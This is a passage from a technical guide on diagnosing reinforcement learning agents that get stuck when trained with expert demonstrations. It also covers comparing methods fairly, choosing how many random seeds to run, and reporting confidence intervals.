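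Starting episodes in later states can also help real agents that are stuck. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that some agents never explored enough to leave poor states, and that randomly resetting them with probability 0.001 per step moved them out. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that practice in later states can improve performance from the normal start.

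But the choice of starting states matters. In the same paper, the door was unlocked in every test state, while in 94% of the failed episodes the agent never got it open. A good result beyond the door therefore couldn't explain most of the failures. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) started episodes from different subsets of a good policy's states. One subset worked as well as the full set, but with another the agent failed to solve the task. A bad result from one starting state is a reason to try several others.

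### Restarting the learner or changing the data

To check whether the learner has become too sure of the expert's action, one can restart from an untrained learner with the same expert and data. The restart should use the lowered expert weight, because a new learner would also get stuck at w = 0.75. In the two-step task, a new learner with p1 = p2 = 0.5 and w = 0.2 reaches 1, while the learner that copied the expert stays at 0.6, so the starting policy must be the cause. If the new learner also gets stuck, the cause is more likely to be the demonstrations or the training objective.

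The most direct test of a suspected false action is to replace it in the data, retrain the clone and continue training. In the two-step task, the new clone would go on to state 2 and choose wrongly there, because the data still don't cover that state. For the half-trained learner at v = 0.25, the ensemble's return would fall from 0.54 to 0.18. The learner's share would then rise, since both stopping before state 2 and choosing correctly in it are better than what the clone does, and the return would eventually reach 1. The initial drop would therefore not be evidence against the diagnosis.

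### Why one lucky run settles nothing

Suppose the half-trained learner starts in state 2 for ten test episodes. It is only guessing, but it has a 17% chance of getting seven or more right, which would put its measured success rate above 0.6. With 100 episodes, the chance of measuring a rate above 0.6 falls to about 2%. Results on real robots can be just as erratic. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* reports a trained policy that succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, then in only 2 of 10 when retested six days later.

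More test episodes don't help if the training run itself was lucky. Testing a lower expert weight requires several training runs from the same saved agent with the lower weight and several with the original weight. Even if the weight makes no difference, the runs with the lower weight may happen to be exactly the ones that escape. With one run of each kind and one escape, the probability of this is 1/2. With three runs of each kind and three escapes, it is 1/20, and with five of each kind and five escapes, it is 1/252.

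### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner earns more just beyond a demonstrated action than that action earns | False action | Replace the action in the data, retrain the clone and continue | Correct or remove the action, or give the learner control in that state |
| The return drops after the agent leaves the demonstrated states while the expert still acts there | Poor coverage | Switch the expert off in those states only | Reduce the expert's weight away from its data, or collect demonstrations there |
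| The learner's entropy is close to zero from the start | Over-confident start | Restart from an untrained learner | Clone for less time, keep some randomness, or copy values instead of actions |
| The imitation term stays small while the task's return is flat | Persistent penalty | Remove the penalty and continue | Shrink the penalty sooner, or use a tolerance that grows |
| Predicted returns differ from the returns the agent then gets | Inaccurate value estimates | Run the current policy from a sample of states and compare | Train the estimates before they guide the policy, or use a critic ensemble |

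A positive result is more informative than a negative one. If removing a suspected cause, such as a penalty, doesn't help, that cause may still be responsible but have been removed too late. It is therefore best to save copies of the agent throughout training and repeat a failed test from an earlier copy.

### Comparing methods fairly

Testing whether a method prevents this problem in general requires comparing it with other methods. For a policy ensemble, the most important comparison, which Wang and Liu left out, is with a plain mixture whose expert weight stays fixed. A second mixture with a trainable weight but no other improvements would show whether training the weight causes the problem.

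Both mixtures need proper tuning. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend trying at least as many settings for each baseline as for the new method. They repeated a well-known comparison in which the SAC algorithm had clearly beaten an older one, DDPG, on HalfCheetah. When they tuned DDPG well and ran each algorithm 30 times, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better, as long as neither began with a period of random actions.

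Methods should also have the same budget of interaction with the environment. Patterson and colleagues prefer to count steps rather than episodes, because one agent may take 100 steps in its first episode and another 9,999. The budget should include the steps used for demonstrations, test runs of the clone and any extra episodes started from later states. Wang and Liu counted the agent's own steps but not those used to train the expert. That is reasonable if the expert already exists, but not if someone has to train it for the purpose.

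The demonstrations should get worse in a controlled way, as in Kadkol and Wong's experiments with one or two randomised skills. It would be even more informative to compare two experts with the same return, one that makes scattered errors and one that always makes the same mistake. A method that copes with the first expert but not the second can handle noise but not systematic errors.

Results should include both learning speed and final return. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for training agents under safety limits and found that the ranking by learning speed differed from the ranking by final reward. LEARN-SAM likewise led in speed rather than in final return. The area under the learning curve is a useful measure of speed because it doesn't depend on a single target.

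### How many runs are enough

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a ranking that changed with more runs. In published scores based on five runs of each algorithm, one called OTR ranked above one called DER on 26 Atari games. After 100 runs of each on the same games, DER appeared to be better.

Whether an effect is positive or negative can depend on the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same training objective gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110.

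The number of runs needed depends on how much they vary and how small a difference one wants to detect. Verma gives a standard formula for the number of runs per method:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the methods. With this many runs, a test at the usual 5% significance level detects the difference 80% of the time. For σ = 0.05, a difference of 0.05 needs 16 runs per method, 0.03 needs 44, and 0.02 needs nearly 100.

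Comparing methods takes more runs when agents sometimes get stuck, because their results vary more. If half the runs of the two-step task end at 0.6 and half at 1, the standard deviation is 0.2. Detecting an improvement of 0.1, equivalent to a quarter of all runs no longer getting stuck, then takes about 63 runs per method. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that such calculations can be inaccurate when the results don't fit the test's assumptions, and results that cluster at two values don't fit a normal distribution.

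Each result should come with a confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the average is. Tomilin and colleagues measured how the 95% interval narrows as runs are added. On average, the interval extended above and below the mean by about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks it was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 differed from them.

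Recommendations for the number of runs vary. Tomilin and colleagues settled on ten. Agarwal and colleagues found that comparing median scores on their Atari games takes 50 to 100. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, recommends at least 100 runs per algorithm and task before relying on bootstrap intervals, which researchers calculate by repeatedly resampling their runs. Few projects can do that many on a large task. Patterson and colleagues show how to get more information from each run by giving both methods the same random starting conditions and calculating the interval for the difference between them.

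Averages can also hide the runs that got stuck. Patterson and colleagues studied an algorithm that failed badly in about 5% of its runs on one task. A set of ten runs would contain no such failure about 60% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and so varies less. But if one run in five gets stuck at 0.6 and the rest reach 1, the interquartile mean is exactly 1. It is better here to plot every run and report the share that got stuck.

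If the budget allows only three runs of the full task, Patterson and colleagues advise choosing an experiment that can be done properly within that budget. A hundred runs of a small task with a known false action would show more clearly whether the agent gets stuck than three runs of a simulated robot would.
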